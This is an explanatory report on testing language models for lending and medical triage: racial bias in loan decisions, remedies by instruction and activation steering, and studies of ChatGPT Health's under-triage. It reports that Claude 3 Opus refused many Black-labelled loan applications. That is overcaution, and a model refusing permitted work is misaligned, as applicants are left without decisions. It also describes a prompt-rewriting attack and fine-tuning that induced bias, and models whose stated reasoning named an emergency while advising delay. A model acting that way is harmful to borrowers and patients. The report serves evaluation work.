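The paper's appendix suggests that the model applied a similar proportional penalty to all Black applicants, rather than a harsher one to those with weak files. In a logistic version of the analysis, the label "Black" cut the odds of approval by about 70%, and this reduction hardly depended on debt or on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The same reduction lowers a 96% chance of approval to about 88%, and an 80% chance to about 55%. A lender that tests mainly on strong files will therefore see a small gap even if the model penalises every Black applicant.

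The researchers gave the same applications to eight models, which differed a great deal:

| Model | Approved, labelled white | Approved, labelled Black | Extra interest if labelled Black (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
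| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 |

All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the three with no measurable approval gap. A lender that uses a model for pricing as well as screening has to test both uses. Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the applications labelled Black, even after up to ten attempts, but nearly all of those labelled white. The approval figures leave out the unanswered applications. In a live system, those applicants would wait for a person to review their case, so a test should count refusals as an outcome.

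The researchers also tested other applicant traits with GPT-4 Turbo. Labeling applicants "Hispanic" lowered their approval rate by 1.2 percentage points compared with giving no label. Applicants aged 70 had an approval rate 1.6 percentage points lower than those aged 30, and interest rates 17 basis points higher. The researchers found no significant gap between men and women.

More realistic signals of race had smaller effects. With names that more than 80% of survey respondents perceived as Black or as white, the gaps were 1.3 points in approvals and 10 basis points in interest rates. Moving an applicant from the city with the smallest Black population share in a state to the one with the largest raised the rate by 6 basis points but did not significantly change approvals. The name result is more relevant for most lenders, since their files contain names but no race label. The 8.5-point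 gap is better evidence of how strongly the model reacts to race when race is stated.

The experiment also gives a good reason to repeat tests. When the researchers reran the April prompts in July, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points, far more than sampling error would explain. A lender still relying on the April result would have underestimated the gap. The provider may have changed something, or the model's output may have varied for other reasons.

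### What newer models do

All eight models are now more than two years old and several generations behind what a lender would buy in late 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment on a 2025 or 2026 model. Newer studies use other applications and prompts, so they can't show whether the 8.5-point gap has shrunk, but they suggest that lenders can't assume its size or direction.

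*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers, found no racial gap in the decisions of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model from 2025. The researchers tested 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed in racially associated names. A test of that size could miss a 1.3-point gap in approvals, but they also found no difference in how strongly the model leaned towards approving, which is a finer measure. Their applications were less realistic than those in the earlier experiment. They chose incomes between $40,000 and $150,000 and loans between $200,000 and $1 million at random, so some applicants wanted loans that no lender would consider.

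Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on synthetic loan applications. In their worked example, where applications differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and seldom cited religion in its stated reasoning. In a parallel test on hiring, four of the seven models favoured candidates with Black-associated names by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Hiring results don't transfer directly to lending, but they are a reason to test loan-screening models for bias both for and against minority groups. The gaps may exist because developers overcorrected an older bias.

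These tests, like others run on finished models, don't show which stage of training caused a gap. Bowen and colleagues suspect training data and modelling choices, but they did not vary either one in their experiment.

### Correcting the gap by instruction

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to be biased. Bowen and colleagues put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question and ran the 6,000 applications again. They also tried telling it to comply with fair-lending laws. The table gives the change from the original prompt, calculated from their regressions at the average credit score.

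| | "Use no bias" | Comply with the law |
|---|---|---|
| White approvals | +0.2 points | −4.2 points |
| Black approvals | +8.8 points | +1.9 points |
| White interest rates | −10.7 basis points | +17.9 basis points |
| Black interest rates | −32.1 basis points | +7.5 basis points |
| Remaining approval gap | none detectable | 2.4 points |
| Remaining rate gap | 14 basis points | 25 basis points |

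The first instruction removed almost all of the approval gap by approving more Black applicants, and it cut the interest rate gap by about 60%. The second closed about 70% of the approval gap, but mostly by refusing more white applicants, and Black applicants ended up with higher interest rates than before. The gaps alone don't show this, so a lender that tries a remedy should report what happened to each group as well as the difference between them.

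Cook and Kazinnik argue against relying on such instructions, because they may mask a bias that remains inside the model. They tested five open models from 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. Given full applications with an explicit race label, the models offered Black applicants rates that were 5 to 32 basis points higher on average, and the offered rate differed by race for 17% to 42% of applicants. Cook and Kazinnik then shifted the models' internal activations along one direction, much as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. To do this, they derived the direction from pairs of sentences that differed only in "Black" or "white", multiplied it by a strength s, and added it to the activations at each layer.

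The researchers tried values of s between −0.2 and 0.2 and kept the one that left the smallest gap. The average gap fell by about a third across models and prompts, and by around 70% in the best cases. With full applications, it fell from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points for Llama 3.1 70B but only from 6.5 to 6.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures probably overstate the method's effect, because the researchers appear to have chosen s on the same 197 applicants they used to report the results. The intervention can also close the gap by making the favored group worse off, as in an example with Mistral where it raised white applicants' rates to those charged to Black applicants.

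The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they report different measurements. Bowen and colleagues measured approvals and rates from one commercial model with and without an instruction. Cook and Kazinnik measured rates from open models with and without an internal correction, and never tried the "use no bias" instruction. They argue against it because the models' layers respond strongly to race and prompts easily shift the results. In one test, they gave Mistral only a credit score and a race label. When they told it that it was a white loan officer, it set rates 31 basis points higher for Black applicants than for white ones. When they told it that it was a Black loan officer, it set them 37 basis points lower. This is good evidence that prompts are fragile, but it doesn't show that a particular instruction fails.

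Tripathy and Buckmann more directly support the worry about masking. Although Gemma 3 treated the two sets of names alike, its internal activations differed, and the difference grew through most of its layers. When the researchers added that difference back into the middle layers, nearly all the affected decisions reversed. The effect was mostly in one direction in Gemma and in the opposite direction in another model, Qwen2.5. However, they multiplied the average difference by between 5 and 40 before adding it, so the result doesn't mean that decisions on ordinary applications are close to being reversed. Their other attacks are easier to imagine in practice. In one, a second language model reworded the prompt, without ever asking Gemma to discriminate, until Gemma disadvantaged applicants with Black-associated names. A small amount of fine-tuning had a similar effect.

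A hidden difference that never changes a decision doesn't wrongly deny anyone a loan, but it could start to affect decisions if the lender rewrites its prompt or fine-tunes the model. An instruction therefore seems a reasonable first remedy, provided the lender treats it as part of the product and repeats the paired test whenever anything around it changes. Most lenders that buy access to a commercial model can't make the internal correction anyway, because they can't alter the model's activations. To settle the dispute over the two remedies, researchers would have to run the same models on the same applications with neither remedy, with each one alone and with both, then check the results on new applications and reworded prompts.

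Withholding the borrower's race may work better than either remedy. When Bowen and colleagues left race out of the prompt for 1,000 real borrowers with their true credit scores, GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates for Black and white borrowers with similar finances differed by a statistically insignificant 5.5 basis points. The prompt also contained no names or cities, which are easy to delete from a form but much harder to remove from bank statements and letters.

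### Agreement with lenders is not accuracy

If a vendor reports that its model agrees with experienced loan officers, the agreement shows at most that the model decides as they do. Real lenders approved 92% of the applications in the mortgage experiment, so a model that approves everyone, as Llama 3 8B did, would agree with them 92% of the time. If the lenders overcharged some group of borrowers, a model that copied them perfectly would do the same.

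Bowen and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates with what lenders charged the 1,000 borrowers, all of whom had received loans. For each extra percentage point that lenders charged relative to the market, the model's rate rose by 0.55 points on average. About 10% of the borrowers later fell at least 30 days behind on payments. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's rate was associated with a 5.9-percentage-point higher chance of falling behind, compared with 2.7 points for the lenders' own pricing. But once the researchers accounted for credit scores, the model's rate added almost no predictive value. The prompt had included the credit score, which probably explains most of the model's apparent skill.

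The repayment data also provide evidence about the racial difference in pricing, though weaker evidence than the paper suggests. When the prompt disclosed the borrowers' true race, the model charged Black borrowers 43 basis points more than white borrowers with similar finances. The researchers argue that this extra charge is unlikely to maximise profit, because the two groups' repayment records were not significantly different. But the estimated difference in repayment is imprecise. After adjustment for finances, Black borrowers' delinquency rate could plausibly have been from 11 percentage points lower than white borrowers' to 6 points higher.

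A lender with its own loan book can run a more useful test. It gives the model past borrowers' files as they stood on the day of application and checks whether the model's ranking predicts default better than the existing credit score. If it doesn't, the lender has little reason to let the model influence the decision. The lender can also compare borrowers from different groups who only just qualified. If one group's marginal borrowers default less often, the lender has probably held that group to a stricter standard. Both checks leave out the applicants the lender refused.

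## Testing a triage model before it is used

Health services seldom learn what happened to every patient they sent home, so researchers usually test triage models against physicians' judgement. They write short descriptions of patients (vignettes), ask physicians to agree how urgently each patient needs care, and count how often the model gives the same answer. The result depends on which patients they choose, how they ask the question and how they score the reply. A 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health shows how large these effects can be. On the same four emergency vignettes, six other models under-triaged between 17% and 50% of the time, depending on the form of the question and the answer.

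### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in the week of its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians assigned the 60 vignettes to four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. They settled on one correct level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

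The researchers ran each vignette 16 times, covering every combination of four features. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some messages included a remark that might sway the judgement, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and some mentioned an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. This paired test varied four features instead of one and produced 960 responses. The researchers prompted ChatGPT Health to explain its view, pick one letter from A to D and state its confidence, even if it would normally ask a question first.

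The main results come from the vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Distinct scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | not possible | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | not possible |

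The tool did worst at the two extremes. One of the journal's reviewers suggested that training data contain too few extreme cases, and the researchers adopted this as a possible explanation. Nobody tested that explanation, and the pattern could also come from preference training or OpenAI's instructions.

Among patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% when it had only their symptoms and 34% when it also had measurements. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, the tool over-triaged a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding in 31 of 32 responses, but some doctors would also want to see that patient.

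The swaying remark had a clear effect only on vignettes with two acceptable levels, where it raised the share of shifted answers from 3% to 13%. Counting answers with and without the remark, 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. But only three of the 480 answers to these vignettes fell below the acceptable range, so nearly all the downward shifts ended at a level the physicians had accepted. The remark's effect is a reason to test further, although it did little measurable damage here.

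The study found no significant effect of race or gender on under-triage. For race, the estimated odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53. The true effect for Black patients could therefore range from about half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage, and the researchers acknowledge that the lack of a significant effect is not evidence of equal treatment.

### Two patients behind the 52%

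The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, each run 16 times. The vignettes described only two patients, each once with measurements and once without. One had a worsening asthma attack, and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32.

Repeated runs of one vignette tend to give the same answer, so they add much less information than new vignettes. A standard correction gives the number of independent responses that a sample is worth:

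effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number per vignette, and ρ is how strongly answers to the same vignette resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). The published counts give a ρ of about 0.62, so the 64 responses carry as much information as 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six, independent ones. Treating all 64 as independent gives a 95% interval of 39% to 64% around the 52%, while three misses in six independent cases give an interval of 12% to 88%. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because the four vignettes describe only two patients, each twice.

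During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent these patients to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would have lowered the headline miss rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192 responses). The researchers ran the extra cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers chose the conditions by hand.

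A reviewer raised the same problem in the journal's *Peer Review File*, adding that the model was not stress-tested 960 times if the variations hardly changed its output. The evidence better supports a narrower finding than the headline. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but usually missed one asthma attack that was still getting worse.

More scenarios also changed a second finding. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line banner to users at risk of suicide. In the first scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory values and in none with them, which suggested that the laboratory values were suppressing it. After five more scenarios, seven in all, the researchers concluded that the banner was unpredictable. In Mount Sinai's press release, a senior author calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support this only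 weakly, since the banner appeared in 17% of responses to the three highest-risk scenarios (16 of 96) and 20% of responses to the other four (25 of 128).

### Explanations that named the danger

In many of the missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health described the danger and then advised waiting. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and blood tests showed raised carbon dioxide. The tool described this as an early sign of poor ventilation, but it cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one response about the diabetic patient, it identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and gave the same advice, although guidelines treat even mild cases as emergencies.

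The prompt asked for the explanation before the letter, so the model had already written the warning when it gave its answer. That order doesn't show what determined the letter, because a reasoning model may settle on it before writing either. For a health service, this means testers have to score the advice separately from the stated reasoning, because a reviewer who sees the right diagnosis in the explanation could easily assume that the advice matches it. Software could also look for cases where the explanation mentions a dangerous condition but the advice is non-urgent, and send them to a nurse.

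Other chatbots make similar errors in psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 23 of 415 responses to emergencies under-triaged the patient (5.5%, interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In both studies, the models treated the absence of a textbook sign as reassurance. The chatbots' explanations for the psychiatric misses often recognised that the patient was deteriorating severely, but justified less urgent care on the grounds that the patient had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent.

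ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was not useful for spotting wrong answers. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and even this small difference disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette.

### Letters or sentences

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

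Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera published their first experiment in March, using 17 scenarios and five models. Accuracy was 63.6% when the models had to pick a letter under the original study's rules and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages freely. In one asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format, the difference was far larger for three of the models. When they had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they answered freely, all three recommended it 25 times out of 25. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

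The first version concluded that natural conversation fixes the models' triage errors, but the experiment was too loosely controlled to support that. It used new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction, and the diabetic patient was much more obviously ill than the one in the original study. Models in the free-answer condition also did not receive the background instructions given in the other condition.

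The second experiment corrected these faults, and the overall result reversed. The researchers gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles. A second physician checked that the versions rewritten in patients' language kept every fact, and two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
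|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free answers to patient-style messages did worst. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their earlier claim doesn't hold in general.

The judges rated every free-text miss in the last column as "within 24 to 48 hours", although most of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day. For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to choose between a level that was too slow and one that was too urgent. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers depended on something the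 patient still had to report or measure, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one message doesn't measure what the model would do with the patient's reply.

The physician who audited some of the answers also disputed the original study's view that an asthma patient who can speak in full sentences after four doses of an inhaler must go to the emergency department. If the physician is right, many of the original 33 misses are disputed cases. The doubt is reasonable for the version with symptoms only, but weaker for the version with measurements, because the guidelines cited in the original study treat low oxygen, reduced airflow and raised carbon dioxide together as impending respiratory failure.

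This asthma vignette with measurements is the strongest evidence against ChatGPT Health that the reply doesn't refute. The product under-triaged it in 13 of 16 responses. The six general models, given the same prompt and required to answer with a letter, sent the patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs, so the forced letter alone can't explain the under-triage. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, which is smaller than most models in the replication, but nobody has tested whether that caused the under-triage. The reply also doesn't account for the over-triage of people who could have stayed at home.

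The objection to forced letters matters most for chatbots that talk to patients, because many triage tools have to produce a category anyway. An emergency department may need a number from one to five, and software that routes patients has to choose between a pharmacy, a GP and a hospital, even if the patient sees only conversational text. A forced-choice test is realistic for these tools if it uses their own categories and instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried adding a long instruction to reason like a frontline clinician. In single runs with this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, up from 86.7% when it gave a bare letter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, down from 81.7%. A supplier could therefore change which patients are sent to hospital by rewriting the prompt, even if the model stays the same.

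### Where the format takes effect

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the format effect inside three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations whether a vignette called for emergency care. While the models were processing the case, the classifier ranked an emergency above a non-emergency 95% to 100% of the time in both formats. Just before the models answered, this fell to about 87% for the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, around 80% for Gemma 3 12B, and roughly 50%, no better than chance, for Qwen3-8B.

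The researchers conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear when a model selects its answer. This is plausible, but the classifier result alone doesn't establish it, because urgency became harder to read by about the same amount when the models answered freely. The better evidence is that internal features responding to the multiple-choice instructions dominated just before the models chose a letter, while the medical features the researchers had identified were inactive. This evidence is so far only correlational, since altering some of the format-related features in the smallest model changed at most two of its 60 answers. The work also locates the effect within the model's computation without identifying a stage of training that produces it.

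Gemma 3 4B was 55% accurate when it answered multiple-choice questions by letter and 72% accurate when it answered in free text, while the 12B version did ten points better with multiple choice. Much of the smaller model's problem came from which letter was assigned to which option, since shuffling the letters raised its accuracy to 70%. A tester can shuffle the letters with little effort and without access to the model's internals.

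### When members of the public describe the case

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the facts. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomised trial in which ordinary people had to supply them. Adults received common medical scenarios and had to decide whether and where to seek care. Some used a language model, and the others used whatever resources they normally would.

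The trial had 1,298 participants and three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Sivanathan and colleagues report that the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the curated text directly. When participants described the scenario, the figure fell below 34.5%, and the participants did no better than the control group. Ranji attributes the fall both to users, who left things out or misread the replies, and to the models, which focused on single terms or answered similar symptoms inconsistently. Sometimes a model mentioned the right condition, but the participant left it out of their final answer.

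These figures are for naming a condition, not choosing a level of care, and the participants weren't ill. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so someone should repeat the trial. Its design is still the most informative here for testing a consumer tool, because it measures what the person decides to do.

The trial also helps explain why the two experiments by Fraile Navarro and colleagues found such modest differences overall. Rewriting a complete case in chatty language lowered accuracy by three points. Missing facts mattered more, since accuracy with free answers was 85% for vignettes with measurements and 73% for those without. A further test, also described by Sivanathan and colleagues, simulated 1,000 headache consultations and gradually removed information. With only 20% of the history left, the models flagged just 13.8% of cases as impossible to decide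 yet, up from 5.2% with a full history, and they didn't consider a wider range of diagnoses.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

A triage nurse hears the main complaint first and the rest of the story over several minutes. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models triage more accurately as this information arrives. They used 425 simulated nurse–patient conversations that language models generated from patient records, and 50 that emergency clinicians wrote. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), after the first four turns and at four later points.

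The researchers scored agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O / Σ(i − j)²E

For each pair of correct level i and model's level j, O is how often the pair occurred and E is how often it would occur if the model assigned the same mix of ratings at random. A model that always gives the correct level scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Because the difference between levels is squared, an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Under-triage and over-triage count equally, so the measure alone can't show whether a tool is safe.

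Given the complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. Every model did worse with conversations, and none improved significantly between the fourth turn and the end. Removing the opening turns, which contain the main complaint, changed the scores at every later point, while removing later turns made almost no difference. Two of the models found the warning signs in the later turns when they had to list them, but this information didn't improve the ratings.

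In a final experiment, models and three clinicians rated the same 50 simulated conversations and could choose when to commit. The clinicians tended to wait longer and scored 0.89 to 0.94. The best model, the open Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.30, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22.

The gap is very large, but several features of the study limit what it implies for a real department. The conversations came from records with known ratings and may make the right level clearer than real patients do, which would help explain the clinicians' near-perfect scores. The sample also had about equal numbers of cases at each level, unlike the patients on a normal day. The models' extended reasoning was off in the main runs, although turning it on helped only one small model, and only slightly. A supplier could also program its tool to ask a fixed set of questions before rating a patient. This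 would keep the tool from settling on a rating early, but the models' scores stayed flat over the whole conversation, which suggests that it wouldn't be enough.

### Comparisons with physicians

The strongest results in favour of language models come from diagnosis in emergency departments. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a blinded comparison on real emergency cases in which o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, outperformed attending physicians at every diagnostic stage measured. A newer agent with access to patient records also reportedly outperformed physicians on a matched subset of more than 500 emergency cases. These results make it hard to argue that such models simply lack medical knowledge.

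Both comparisons relied on text clinicians had already prepared. Even at initial triage, o1 received structured notes written by physicians. The agent's simulated patients drew their histories from discharge summaries, and the researchers left out cases with incomplete documentation. The o1 study also found no significant advantage for the model in including diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which matter more to triage than the most likely diagnosis. These studies support testing a model as a second reader of a nurse's notes, but they provide little evidence for letting it question patients alone. Performance in Srirag and colleagues' study was lower on conversations than on written records, which is a reason to expect worse results when a model questions patients itself.

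People make triage errors too. Srirag and colleagues cite studies that measured mis-triage by nurses across US emergency departments. A health service should run its existing triage on the same cases as the model and compare the errors, because a model with a 10% miss rate could be better or much worse than current practice.

### A test plan for a triage service

The service should start with test cases drawn from its own patients' first messages and call transcripts, with identifying details removed. These contain the spelling mistakes, vague timings and irrelevant worries that vignettes leave out. Several clinicians should rate each case independently, ideally knowing what later happened to the patient, and the service should keep their disagreements in the results. As with loan models, testers must run the cases through the complete product. If the product answers in sentences, they need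 to decide beforehand how to score advice such as "be seen today".

Testers should also write an incomplete version of each emergency case. They remove the fact that makes the case urgent, such as a headache that peaked within seconds, from the opening message and put it in a prewritten answer that the tool receives only if it asks. They then record how often the tool asks and what it finally recommends. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for scripted exchanges of this kind. Another useful variant adds a reassuring remark from a relative. If patients will use the tool alone, a smaller trial with members of the public should follow, scored on what the participants decide to do.

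Results have to be broken down by urgency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) reports on two systems and 10,030 emergency encounters. The better system under-triaged about 13% of all patients but 67% of those at level 1, the most urgent, nearly always by one level. The other under-triaged 85% of level 1 patients and put 45% of them at level 3 or lower, which is far more dangerous. *ELICITED* (2026), an interactive triage benchmark, also found that models ranked differently depending on the size of the error counted, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 stated lower confidence when they made severe under-triage errors. Newer models' confidence may therefore be worth testing as a trigger for human review, despite the poor result for ChatGPT Health. How many unnecessary referrals to accept for each emergency caught is a separate choice, which depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency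 than to refer someone unnecessarily.

Finally, the test needs many distinct emergencies, including ones that are still developing. If a tool misses none of n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, so 60 emergencies without a miss are enough to rule out a rate above 5%, and 300 are enough to rule out a rate above 1%. If it misses 15 of 300, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 8%. Running 20 emergencies 15 times each also gives 300 responses, but if answers to the same case are as alike as they were in the ChatGPT Health study, they provide only as much information as about 31 independent responses. A few repeats per case are enough to measure random variation. In a service where one contact in 100 is an emergency, collecting 300 emergencies would take about 30,000 consecutive contacts, so the testers will probably have to search past records. They should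 then report the emergency results separately, because the sample will no longer have the service's normal mix of patients.

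## Setting the decision threshold openly

A triage model that refers more patients to hospital catches more emergencies but also causes more wasted visits. A health service can choose this trade-off deliberately by setting a decision threshold, the estimated probability of an emergency above which the model refers a patient. The threshold follows from how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to cause a wasted visit. If nobody states that ratio, the model's decisions still imply one, and clinicians might reject it if they saw it.

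### From two costs to one threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency, F the cost of a false alarm (an unnecessary referral) and M the cost of a miss. If the service refers the patient, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because the referral is unnecessary with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, the expected cost is pM. Referring is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

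refer when p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. Of every eleven patients with that probability, on average one has an emergency and ten don't. Sending in all eleven causes ten unnecessary visits, which is as bad as the one miss caused by sending in none. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and if a miss is 100 times worse, it is about 1%.

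Many services have a third option, such as a call from a nurse, and so need two thresholds. Suppose a call has a loss of 0.3 on the same scale and always leads to the right decision. It is better than keeping the patient at home when 10p > 0.3, and better than a referral when 1 − p > 0.3. The service should then keep patients whose p is below 3% at home, refer those above 70% and call everyone in between. Nurses make mistakes, which add to the expected loss from a call and narrow that range.

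A lender can use the same rule, with default as the event it wants to catch. Suppose it gains $800 if the borrower repays and loses $5,000 if the borrower defaults. It should refuse when the default risk exceeds 800/(800 + 5,000), or 13.8%. A model that treats the loss as $10,000 refuses above 800/10,800, or 7.4%, so it also turns away applicants whose risk is between 7.4% and 13.8%. An applicant with a 10% risk would have earned the lender an expected 0.9 × 800 − 0.1 × 5,000, or $220. The model estimated every risk correctly, but these denials are wrong by the lender's own standard, and a paired test wouldn't find them.

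Developers often choose the threshold that maximises a general accuracy score such as F1. F1 combines the share of defaults caught with the share of flagged loans that default, and ignores what each error costs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of conventional credit models, recommends using an explicit cost ratio instead. Its results suggest that doing so matters more than which strong model is chosen, though they come from a single public dataset.

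### Recovering a model's implied cost ratio

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning to reinterpret the ChatGPT Health test, in which the product under-triaged 52% of emergency responses. They argue that much of the failure came from how the product weighed the two errors, and less from an inability to recognise serious illness.

They asked models two questions about each vignette, in separate conversations. The first asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care now, and didn't mention costs. The second asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. The researchers tested two models each from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) and DeepSeek (V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash). Each model ran at three levels of reasoning,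 for a total of 18 configurations.

They then worked out which cost ratio best explained each configuration's decisions, a method economists call revealed preference. If a model refers most patients to whom it gives a probability above 25%, and few below, it acts as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm. Decisions are seldom perfectly consistent, so the method fits a logistic curve, which for two actions is:

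P(refer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Mp − F(1 − p))))

The fitting procedure finds the M and F that make the model's actual decisions most probable. If M is 12 and F is 4, their ratio is 3 and the threshold is 25%. The curve then predicts that the model refers about 92% of the patients it gives a 40% probability, and about 8% of those it gives 10%. Doubling both M and F would make the switch from not referring to referring sharper but leave the threshold unchanged, so only their ratio describes the model's priorities.

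To separate priorities from the ability to recognise emergencies, the researchers also checked how well the probabilities ranked the patients. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms, and plotting one against the other at each threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

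The main analysis used 576 responses or case variants, 64 of them emergencies, and excluded 384 in which physicians had been unsure whether to recommend the emergency department or a prompt appointment. The areas ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Other models in the main comparison, with no stated priority, caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

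The researchers then added a ratio to the prompt stating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, from 1:100 (a false alarm is 100 times worse) to 100:1 (a miss is 100 times worse). Across the models, this moved decisions along most of the curve, up to catching roughly 100% of emergencies. With ratios of 5:1 or 10:1, GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

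Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft, and a third did the research during an internship there. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the model was capable and needed better instructions. The paper's data and code are public, which makes the analysis easier to check.

### Was the threshold really the problem?

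The paper makes a good case that a model's default is a value judgement. Its explanation of ChatGPT Health's misses is less secure.

All 64 emergencies are variants of the asthma patient and the diabetic patient from the original test, so an area of 0.95 to 0.99 shows that the models ranked these two patients above most of the others. It is weak evidence of how they would rank a stroke patient or a septic child. When the researchers added textbook emergencies and the disputed cases, the areas fell to between 0.86 and 0.94. That set covers more conditions, but some of the patients labeled as emergencies are ones for whom physicians would have accepted an appointment within 24 to 48 hours.

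ChatGPT Health's result also lay below GPT-5-mini's curve. At the same false-alarm rate, decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies, so a different threshold alone does not explain the whole gap. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the product may not follow a single consistent trade-off.

The original study supports that suggestion. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in cases where physicians accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the appointment 73% of the time. It also over-triaged most of the patients who could have stayed at home, which suggests a tendency to choose the middle categories rather than a preference for saving hospital visits. An analysis that only records whether each patient was referred to the emergency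 department can't detect this tendency.

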